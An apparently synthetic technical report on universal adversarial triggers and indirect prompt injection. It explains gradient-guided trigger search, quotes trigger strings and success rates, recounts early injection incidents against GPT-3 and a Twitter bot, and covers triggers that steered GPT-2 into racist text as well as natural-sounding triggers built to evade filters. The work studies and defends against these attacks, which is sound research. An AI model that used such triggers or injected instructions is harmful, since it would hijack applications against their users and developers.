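# Universal adversarial triggers and indirect prompt injection in language-model applications

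## How a language-model application assembles its input, and who can write to it

A language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of the text it receives. A language-model application is a product that feeds such a model text from several sources and may act on its output, such as a chatbot that searches the web, a coding assistant, or a program that sorts a person's email. Prompt injection is an attack on these applications in which text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Both attacks covered in this report exploit the way an application assembles its input. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues found universal adversarial triggers, which are fixed token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever input they accompany. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, demonstrated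 indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through content the application retrieves.

### Three sources, one sequence

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each integer in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers used in all later calculations. The context is the single sequence of tokens the model processes before it answers.

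Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a study of automated attacks, write the context as a triple:

C = (s, u, d)

Here s is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is outside data. The outside data may consist of many segments d₁, d₂, …, such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool replies, messages from other agents and stored memory.

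Take an email assistant that a company gives its staff. The system prompt s describes the job (help with office mail, keep replies short) and lists two tools, one that searches the mailbox and one that sends a message. An employee types u, a request to summarise the morning's mail. The application fetches three emails: d₁ from a colleague, d₂ from a newsletter, d₃ from a stranger. Its code then joins everything into one string, with a short marker m ahead of each part to label its origin, and the tokenizer T converts the string:

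input = T(mₛ + s + mᵤ + u + m_d + d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

If s comes to 300 tokens, u to 12 and the emails to 900, the model receives a little over 1,200 integers in a row. The 1,150th comes from the stranger's email, but the integer doesn't indicate its source, because the same word in the system prompt would have produced the same integer.

So the triple describes the application's code, where the three parts are separate variables, but the model receives them as one sequence. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, made this point in a May 2023 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), about delimiters, the quotation marks or similar symbols that developers put around untrusted text. He defeated a delimited summarising prompt without typing a delimiter. His input supplied a finished summary and then set a new task, and the model moved on to the new task. Markers are tokens like the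 rest. Developers do train models to treat text after one marker differently from text after another, but models learn this to varying degrees. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many security flaws in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

An agent, an application that chooses and calls tools over several steps, repeats this loop. The model's output triggers a tool call, the application adds the tool's reply to d, and the model reads the longer context before choosing the next step. Text added at the second step is normally still in the context at the ninth. If the application keeps a memory between sessions, the text can also reappear in later sessions.

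### Who can write to each part

An input channel is any route by which text enters the context. The email assistant has several, which differ widely in who can write to them.

| Part of the context | In the email assistant | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| s, system prompt | Job description, list of tools | The developer, plus anyone whose text the developer's code inserts there |
| u, user message | The request for a summary | The employee, plus the author of anything the employee pastes in |
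| d, outside data | Three emails, later the tools' replies | Anyone who knows the address; for an assistant that browses, anyone who can publish or edit a page it may open |

The input u is not always the user's own words (second entry, right-hand column). One delivery route that Greshake and colleagues list is a snippet that a user copies from an attacker's website and pastes into a chatbot.

NIST classifies attackers by what they control. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model, and so write u. An attacker with resource control can alter documents or pages that the model will take in at runtime, and so write part of d. Someone who emails the assistant's owner has resource control over one segment without breaking into any system.

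Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the embeddings would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and observe what comes back. Damianakis and Psounis assume a black-box attacker who never sees the weights or the system prompt but does see the transcript of each attempt and whether the attempt worked. This assumption favors the attacker, as they acknowledge, because someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger rarely learns what the assistant did with it.

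An application trusts an input channel if it allows text from that channel to determine its actions, whether or not the text is true. The assistant can usefully report that, according to d₃, an invoice is overdue, even if the invoice is fake. It trusts the channel only if d₃ could cause it to pay. In the usual design, the application trusts s most, u within the limits that s sets, and d not at all. Damianakis and Psounis write that a well-aligned model follows instructions only from the developer and the user, and treats everything in d as "inert data".

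Treating d as inert is the right aim when the user wants a summary, but users also make other kinds of requests. In an October 2025 statement about OpenAI's browser agent, which Willison reproduces, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described asking the agent to put ingredients in a shopping cart as generally safer than asking it to review one's emails and take whatever actions they need. The second request lets the content of the emails partly determine what the assistant does. The assistant should act on the colleague's message about moving a meeting and disregard the stranger's message about forwarding a file, but no label on d distinguishes the two. Better markers would therefore not remove all of the difficulty of prompt injection, because some of it comes from what people want these products to do.

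### How direct prompt injection got its name

The first attacks to attract notice came from people typing into applications. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published several examples against GPT-3, a model OpenAI sold access to. In one, he told the model to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. In a longer version, he warned the model that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and told it to keep translating regardless, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

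The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed the name "prompt injection". Developers were already selling products that combined a prewritten instruction with whatever the user typed, and he compared the attack to SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program inserts a user's entry, such as a username, into a database command. An attacker enters text that contains another command, and the database executes it. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the instructions he had placed before the untrusted text. Within days, people used tweets to attack a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which answered any mention of remote work. They extracted its instructions and made it post a threat against the president.

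According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, but did not make the report public until 22 September. Willison has since credited the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May, four months before Willison's own post.

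The comparison with SQL injection also suggested a fix. Parameterised queries largely solved the problem for databases by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. Willison wanted GPT-3 to offer the same separation, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, replied that one of OpenAI's models already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. Separating the parameters had not stopped the model from following instructions in the data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the parameterised approach looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

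Perez and Ribeiro (2022) began measuring these attacks that November in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They divided the attacks into goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen string instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts the application's instructions. They attacked 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page with combinations of a command, a row of separator characters and a target string.

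Perez and Ribeiro compared five GPT-3 models and found text-davinci-002 the most vulnerable. Goal hijacking succeeded against it in 58.6 percent of attacks with a ten-character separator and 43.6 percent with none. A harmless target string raised the figure to 70 percent. Prompt leaking was harder and depended heavily on phrasing. A plain request to print the instructions worked 2.9 percent of the time, while a request to spell-check them worked 12.1 percent of the time, or 23.6 percent with one more word added. The results give only modest support to their conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable, because all five models belong to one family and attacks succeeded less often against curie (23.8 percent) than against the smaller babbage (29.5 percent). The effect of wording is better supported, and it means that any single success rate for injection depends partly on the attacker's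 phrasing.

### Injection and jailbreaks

All of these are direct prompt injection, in which the person who types u overrides s and harms the application's developer. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider writes part of d and usually harms the user, who asked for a summary and may never see the outsider's text.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon. It targets the behavior that the model's developer trained into it, and it doesn't require an application. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

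Some sources draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. NIST treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as overlapping kinds of "direct prompting attack", and describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt. Greshake and colleagues also count attacks that get round content restrictions as prompt injection. The techniques overlap, and an email could carry a jailbreak, but the two threats call for different responses. A company whose employees have no wish to misuse their email assistant need not worry much about jailbreaks, but it still has to guard against malicious emails from strangers.

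### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the numbers in this field are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. An attempt is one run of one attack. A scenario is a fixed situation, such as a particular assistant handling a particular request, with a planted instruction to forward a particular file. Researchers usually count a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of the allowed attempts succeeds. Perez and Ribeiro report the share of attacks that succeed, while Damianakis and Psounis report the share of scenarios and state how many attempts they allowed.

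The two can be far apart. Suppose that every attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5 percent and 20 attempts, this comes to 64 percent. The same attack on the same assistant would then have a success rate of 5 percent in one paper and 64 percent in another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends reporting p for this reason, since an attacker needs only one success. It also gives 1/p as roughly the number of tries for near-certain success, which is too low. 1/p is the average number of tries needed for the first success. In this example that is 20, and an attacker who tries 20 times still has about a one-in-three chance of never succeeding. Reaching a 99 percent chance of success takes 90 tries.

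The formula also cannot convert one published rate into the other, because p varies between scenarios. Suppose 100 scenarios are each attacked 20 times, and 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 5 percent per attempt. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, at least one attack succeeds in about 64 of them. If attacks always succeed in five scenarios and never in the other 95, the count is only five, and more attempts would not raise it. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which holds at best for static attacks, where the attacker fixes the text in advance. In adaptive attacks, the attacker revises the text after each failure, so later attempts may be stronger than earlier ones.

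Definitions of success differ as well. Perez and Ribeiro counted an attack as successful if a specified string appeared in the output or the prompt leaked. In tests of agents, a program usually checks whether the harmful action took place, such as sending an email.

Six kinds of evidence help show how far an application can trust its input channels. Optimisation experiments search for tokens that redirect a model. Demonstrations show that an attack can work on a given application, but not how often. Theoretical work concerns whether a model of this design could guarantee that it never treats data as instructions. Most figures for how often attacks succeed come from benchmarks and public competitions. Field observation covers flaws and attacks in deployed products, and trials of defences measure how much of the problem a developer can remove.

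## Optimisation experiments: finding short token sequences that redirect a model

Researchers find universal adversarial triggers by automated search. A program starts with a filler string such as "the the the" and measures how far a model is from producing an output the researchers chose. It then replaces the filler words, one at a time, with tokens that bring the model closer to that output. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports such searches against text classifiers, models that answer questions about a passage, and the language model GPT-2.

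### Earlier attacks on images and text

The idea that one disturbance could work on almost any input comes from computer vision. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that would make an image classifier mislabel most photographs. Their program went through 10,000 images. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, the program added the smallest further change that would succeed, then weakened the pattern if it exceeded a fixed limit, set so that people could barely see it. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks the researchers attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30 percent of one network's labels, although 500 images cannot cover the 1,000 categories the network had to tell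 apart.

Text can't be altered as subtly as pixels can, because replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding text and leaving the original unchanged. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a span of consecutive words from the paragraph. For each question, they changed the names, numbers or adjectives, combined the altered question with a fake answer to form a statement, and paid crowd workers to correct the grammar. They then added the statement to the end of the paragraph. It looked relevant but didn't contradict the true answer.

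Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. On the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6 percent of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 percent when the added sentence was picked at random from the approved ones. In another version, a program assembled ten-word strings, without regard to grammar, by repeatedly querying the model, and the average for the four models dropped to 6.7 percent. Retraining raised one model's score against the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4 percent, but the model had apparently just learned to ignore the last sentence, because it scored only 39.2 percent when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock of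 fake answers.

Jia and Liang had to build a new distraction for every question. They also had no efficient way of choosing words, and their string-building program could query a model thousands of times for one example. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a faster method for attackers with white-box access. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character change at once, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model for each one. The main target was a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence for more than 90 percent of the stories.

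HotFlip worked less well on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the new word was close in meaning and had the same part of speech. Under those rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. *White-to-Black* (2019) also pointed out that HotFlip starts from scratch on each text. Wallace and colleagues kept HotFlip's estimate but averaged it over many texts. Like Jia and Liang, they added words and left the original ones unchanged.

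### The objective and the swap estimate

Write t for an input, t_adv for the trigger, and f(t_adv; t) for the model's output when the trigger stands in front of the input. The target output is ỹ. A loss function L gives a number that falls as the model assigns ỹ a higher probability. For classifiers, Wallace and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The search looks for the trigger that achieves

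min E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

where E is the average over inputs drawn from a collection T. The averaging makes the attack universal. A string that worked only on reviews of horror films would leave the loss high on every other review, and the search would prefer a string that worked more widely. "Universal" is relative to T, though, and T is always one dataset, and often only part of it, such as the positive reviews.

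Nobody can test every string. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are eight trillion three-word triggers. The search therefore relies on the gradient. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now at position i in the trigger, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, averaged over a batch of inputs. Swapping in a token with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − eᵢ) · gᵢ

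where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same kind of estimate on one text at a time to find the change that most increases the loss on the correct answer. Wallace and colleagues looked for the change that most decreases the loss on the target.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose each embedding contains two numbers instead of the hundreds in a real one. The current token has the embedding (0, 0), the gradient is (0.5, −1), and the vocabulary contains three other tokens.

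| Candidate embedding | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 | −1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) | +1.5 |

The token at (−1, 1) has the largest estimated fall in loss, but the estimate may be wrong. It assumes that the slope at the current embedding stays constant, while the loss may curve between there and the new token's embedding. The program therefore has to put the new token into the trigger, run the model forward on the batch, and measure the loss. Suppose the loss was 2.3 before the swap, and the estimate predicts 0.8 for (−1, 1) and 1.8 for (1, 1). If the forward passes return 1.9 and 1.6, then (1, 1) was the better choice, and a program that tested only the token with the lowest predicted loss would have missed it.

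The program therefore works through the trigger from left to right, shortlisting the k tokens with the best estimates at each position. It tries each one in the trigger, measures the loss, and keeps the b best sequences before moving to the next position. This is beam search with beam size b. After the last position, the program starts again with a new batch of inputs, and it continues until the trigger stops changing. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues set k to 100 and b to 1, so a pass over the six positions of that trigger takes 600 measurements, compared with 300,000 for testing every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. They found that a larger beam made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably on SQuAD, where they used k = 20 and b = 5. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers.

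The search needs white-box access, but using the result does not. Once the string exists, anyone can paste it in front of an input.

### Three words in front of a film review

The simplest experiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The target was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and was common before transformers. Wallace and colleagues excluded a published list of sentiment words from the search, because answering "negative" after the word "awful" is hardly a mistake. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, which means it labelled about 71 percent of them negative. A trigger for the opposite direction cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent.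 Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, it was 46 percent with one added word and 13 percent with ten.

The experiment lacks a comparison with random words. Putting any three odd words in front of a sentence might cause some of the fall. Even if the particular words matter, trying enough random combinations might work as well as using gradients.

A small rerun bears on the second possibility. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient-guided search with one that drew words at random and kept those with the best measured loss. On positive sentences, the random search cut the model's accuracy from 91 percent to 11, and the gradient-guided search cut it to 9. On negative sentences, accuracy fell from 89 percent to 20 with the random search and to 9 with the gradient-guided one. The gradient helped, but only slightly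 on positive sentences. However, the rerun allowed sentiment words, and both searches returned insults or praise, which are easy to find by chance. A random search would probably do worse under the 2019 rules, which excluded such words. The rerun also tested the word "bad" three times in a row, which left accuracy at 38 percent, while the 2019 trigger reached 29 percent on a similar task without any word from the sentiment list. The models may differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the 2019 search had found something stronger than an obvious cue.

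In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs real reviews to find triggers. They altered strings of words until the model classified them as positive or negative with as much confidence as possible, then searched for triggers on these artificial texts. The resulting trigger reduced accuracy on real positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent, the same as a trigger found with real data. That fall is less impressive than it looks, because both triggers contain the word "useless", although Singla and colleagues say that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. The match between the two methods is more useful, because it means that access to the model can be enough to find an effective trigger.

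The effect is not limited to LSTMs. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, attacked DistilBERT, a small transformer, and cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 percent to 2.4 percent with five tokens and to 0.4 percent with ten. They do not mention excluding sentiment words.

### One word and the artefacts in SNLI

The largest effects came from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (it must be true), contradicts it, or is neutral (it might be true). Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, and put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for trigger words using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They also tested the words on a third model,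 DA-ELMo, which they did not use in the search. It combines DA with ELMo embeddings, which change with the surrounding words. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set, in percent, before and after adding one of the trigger words.

| True label and added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, "nobody" | 89.5 → 0.03 | 89.5 → 0.15 | 90.9 → 0.50 |
| Neutral, "nobody" | 84.6 → 0.53 | 79.7 → 8.5 | 83.0 → 13.6 |
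| Contradiction, "joyously" | 86.3 → 73.3 | 84.8 → 70.9 | 85.2 → 60.7 |

Negation does not explain all of the errors these triggers cause. Because "nobody" is a negation, a model that switches from entailment to contradiction may be responding to a real change in meaning. But a neutral pair should stay neutral, since if a claim might be true, its negation might be true as well. DA instead labelled 91.5 percent of the neutral pairs as contradictions. "Championship", which negates nothing, reduced DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06 percent, and DA labelled nearly all of them neutral.

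For a given label, one fixed word controlled the model's answer almost regardless of the surrounding sentences. This experiment comes closest of the 2019 experiments to complete control that does not depend on the input, and it also has the best explanation.

The explanation starts with the dataset's crowd workers, who saw a premise, usually a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers had taken shortcuts. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. A simple classifier that never saw the premises got 67 percent of the labels right, against 34 percent for always choosing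 the most common label. The more elaborate models had learned the same shortcuts. ESIM scored 92.6 percent on the pairs the simple classifier had got right and 71.3 percent on the rest, and DA scored 92.4 and 69.4 percent.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

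The fraction compares how often the word and label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, contradictions containing the word would make up 0.33 percent of the data. If they actually make up 0.9 percent, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI this way and looked up their triggers. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word, and "sleeping" was above the 99.9th percentile. They then used words with very high PMI as triggers, without any search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5 and 3.8 percent. This second test is stronger evidence than the ranking, which alone could be a side effect of something else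 the search exploited. Singla and colleagues also found that the words most informative about a label work as triggers.

Artefacts may also explain why the triggers worked less well on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this pattern because it cannot increase the overlap for every pair.

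These artefacts recur across generations of data and models. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses in the human-written SNLI reached 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on hypotheses written by GPT-4. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the main cues for contradiction that a hypothesis-only model learns from SNLI.

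### Planting an answer in a passage

On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model give a target answer they had chosen for each type of question: a phrase about killing Americans for "why", "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". Each trigger contained its target answer, and they searched for the words to put around it. They placed the same trigger in front of the paragraph for every question of that type. They ran the search on 2,000 examples held out from the training data and tested the triggers on SQuAD's development set.

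Wallace and colleagues attacked BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network that selects the start and end of a span. The attack success rate is the share of questions, with one attempt at each, for which the model's answer exactly matched the target. As a baseline, they inserted the target answer alone.

| Question type | Questions | BiDAF, target answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | ELMo model, shortened trigger |
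|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 9.5% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

The only SQuAD figure in the paper's abstract is a 72 percent success rate on "why" questions, which comes from a different model than the one the trigger was optimised against. Wallace and colleagues optimised the trigger against BiDAF, where it worked on 31.6 percent of "why" questions (49 out of 155). On a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, the same trigger worked on 49.7 percent. They then deleted tokens from it, querying the ELMo model to see which deletions helped, and the shortened trigger worked on 72.9 percent. The abstract's figure therefore describes the most successful combination of model, question type and trigger, after some tuning against that model. The same shortening procedure produced a "who"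 trigger that worked on fewer than one in ten questions. For BiDAF, which the search attacked directly, a success rate of a third to a half is a fairer summary.

Testing the target answer alone provides a better baseline than any in the sentiment experiment. It shows that the surrounding words matter much more for "why" questions than for "when" questions, where the model chose a bare date as its answer more than a quarter of the time. When Wallace and colleagues kept the surrounding words but replaced the target answers with others ("los angeles" for "new york", for instance), the success rates were between 40.8 and 49.2 percent, so an attacker could change the target answer without running a new search.

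To explain these results, Wallace and colleagues first tried the method that had worked for SNLI. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which words tend to occur within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. "Because" ranked highest for "why" questions and appears in the trigger, but other trigger words never occurred near an answer. Triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better overall than the target answer alone, and the one they report for "why" questions failed every time. Shuffling the words around the target cut the average success rate from 31.6 to 1.7 percent on "why" questions, but only from 42.9 to 34.8 percent on "where" questions. Simple associations between words and question types evidently account for some of the effect but leave much of it unexplained.

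In another test, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that a question about the date of a battle became just "when?". BiDAF then chose the planted answer for 100 percent of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96 percent of "why" questions. They conclude that the model relies heavily on type matching, which means selecting a span of the right kind, such as a date for "when". The result also suggests that the triggers fail on many full questions because the other words sometimes provide enough information for the model to select the true answer.

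### GPT-2 and offensive text

GPT-2 posed a harder problem for the search, because it has no fixed set of answers. A model that writes fluent text will try to continue the user's words, so no trigger can force the same sentence every time. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed at a kind of content, racist statements. For a target statement y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, they minimised the average of

Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

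where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the next token of the statement, after the trigger, the user's text and the part of the statement already written. As p rises towards 1, the logarithm falls, so a lower total means that the model finds the racist statements more likely. At first they used tweets as the target statements and the user inputs. Later they found that thirty statements of about ten words each, with no user input at all, gave similar results.

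The search against the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, returned six sub-word tokens that are mostly nonsense and end in an ordinary word for a racial group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 samples from the trigger, labelled them by hand and judged 63 percent to be explicitly racist. The figure was 2 percent when they gave the model only the trigger's final word, so that word alone does not explain the result. The same trigger produced explicitly racist text in 58 percent of samples from a 345-million-parameter version, which the search had not used.

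The detailed labels for the smaller model are 63 percent racist, 20 percent racial but not racist, 25 percent offensive in other ways and 2 percent neither, which adds up to 110. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and it could be the 63. The labels for the larger model add up correctly. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that such judgements are highly subjective. More importantly for universality, they generated the samples from the trigger alone, with no user text after it. The only evidence that the trigger works whatever the user writes is a few printed examples. An error of ten points would still leave a large difference between 63 and 2 percent, but that difference measures the trigger's effect when it is the whole prompt. The SNLI and SQuAD results are much better evidence of control across inputs.

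Wallace and colleagues largely explain the SNLI triggers and partly explain the SQuAD triggers, but they do not explain why the GPT-2 trigger works, and simply call it nonsensical. Subhash and colleagues later studied the same trigger to find out why. Racist outputs became rarer with each word they deleted from the front. They also tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words. Only six led to coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the word for a racial group. When they replaced that word with the name of another group or nationality, the output was offensive about the new group. When they replaced it with random English words, only 5 out of 100 gave problematic text. These results suggest that the nonsense tokens set the tone and the last word supplies the subject.

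Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and averaging these lists gives a single point for a whole sentence. They calculated this point for the trigger, the racist statements used in the search, other racist sentences, and harmless sentences on various topics, then reduced the points to fewer dimensions to compare distances. The trigger lay close to both sets of racist sentences and further from the rest, including positive sentences about the same groups. They suggest that the model processes the trigger much as it would a meaningful racist sentence, and continues accordingly.

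The idea is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture, and the deletion and word-order tests used only one trigger. Triggers against vaccination and for a flat earth lay close to sentences on both sides of the argument, which suggests that a trigger's position reflects its topic more than its opinion. The reasoning may also be circular. The representations come from GPT-2's last layer, from which the model computes its next word, so a trigger that makes racist continuations likely will probably have a representation similar to that of racist text, whatever makes the trigger work.

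### An attacker who edits a web page

Wallace and colleagues note in describing the SQuAD experiment that search engines and home assistants use reading-comprehension models to answer questions. They write that an adversary could modify a web page to make such a model give malicious or vulgar answers. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this route four years later as indirect prompt injection. NIST calls the attacker's capability resource control.

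Wallace and colleagues placed each trigger directly in front of a Wikipedia paragraph that the model was certain to receive, so they did not carry out this attack. An attacker on the open web would first have to get the page retrieved, and the application might split it up or discard the part with the trigger. Position alone can make a large difference. When Wallace and colleagues moved a set of triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end, success on "who" questions fell from 34.4 to 13.5 percent, but success on "why" questions rose from 31.6 to 37.4 percent. Visitors to the page might also notice a string of punctuation and repeated question words. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to make triggers less conspicuous by favoring common grammatical patterns and strings that GPT-2 finds probable. They still reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 4 percent, but their phrases were plainly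 insulting, so the result is little evidence of whether a harmless-looking phrase could do the same.

The 2019 models could also do less than a language-model application. The sentiment classifier chose between two labels, and BiDAF could only copy words from the paragraph, so the worst the web-page attacker could achieve with it was a false or offensive answer. GPT-2 only continued its input. None of the models had a system prompt or had learned to follow instructions, so the experiments could not test whether outside text makes a model abandon the developer's instructions. The narrower finding that carries over is that someone who can only add a few tokens to a model's input can determine its output across many different inputs, and those tokens need not contain anything a person would recognise as a command.

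The hypothetical web-page attacker would also lack white-box access, because a search engine does not normally publish its model's weights. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the attacker could train a similar model, find a trigger that works on it, and use that trigger on the real target.

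## Transfer experiments: whether one trigger works on other models and inside retrieved pages

Wallace and colleagues called a trigger "universal" if it worked across inputs, but moving a trigger from a stand-in model to the real target requires more than that. A trigger could also be universal across models, so that it works on models that weren't used to find it, or across positions, so that it works anywhere in a longer context. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually needs all three kinds of universality, because they rarely know the user's request, the model behind the application, or how the application will split the page.

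### Triggers that look like ordinary English

An attacker's trigger may also have to get past a filter, and a string like "zoning tapping fiennes" looks easy to catch. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that its three words have an average frequency of 14 in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary inputs. They looked for triggers that would stand out less. Their program starts with a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. It then uses the gradient to adjust the numbers, not the words, and leaves the grammar to the generator. If the numbers drift too far from their starting values the generator produces bad English, so the program keeps them within a fixed distance. It repeats this from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with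 the lowest value of

m₁ + 0.05 m₂

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy when the phrase is present and m₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is lower for more ordinary text.

The phrase "combined energy efficiency" cut an LSTM's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.6 to 20.0 percent. A natural-sounding eight-word phrase cut it to 8.6 percent, and an eight-word trigger from the 2019 search cut it to 2.9 percent. The gap was wider on positive reviews, where accuracy fell to 27.0 percent with the natural-sounding phrase and 15.5 percent with the 2019 trigger. Natural wording therefore makes the attack less effective but somewhat harder to detect. Crowd workers judged the new attack texts natural 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for texts containing the older kind of trigger and 83 percent for real texts.

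Song and colleagues also attacked a model trained on SNLI. Their triggers had a lower GPT-2 loss than the real hypotheses, so a filter that rejects improbable text would let them through. However, a trigger that makes sense can also change the right answer. One SNLI trigger describes a man drowning, and adding it to the start of a neutral hypothesis may make that hypothesis contradict the photo caption. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers. The film-review results are less exposed to this problem because Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words.

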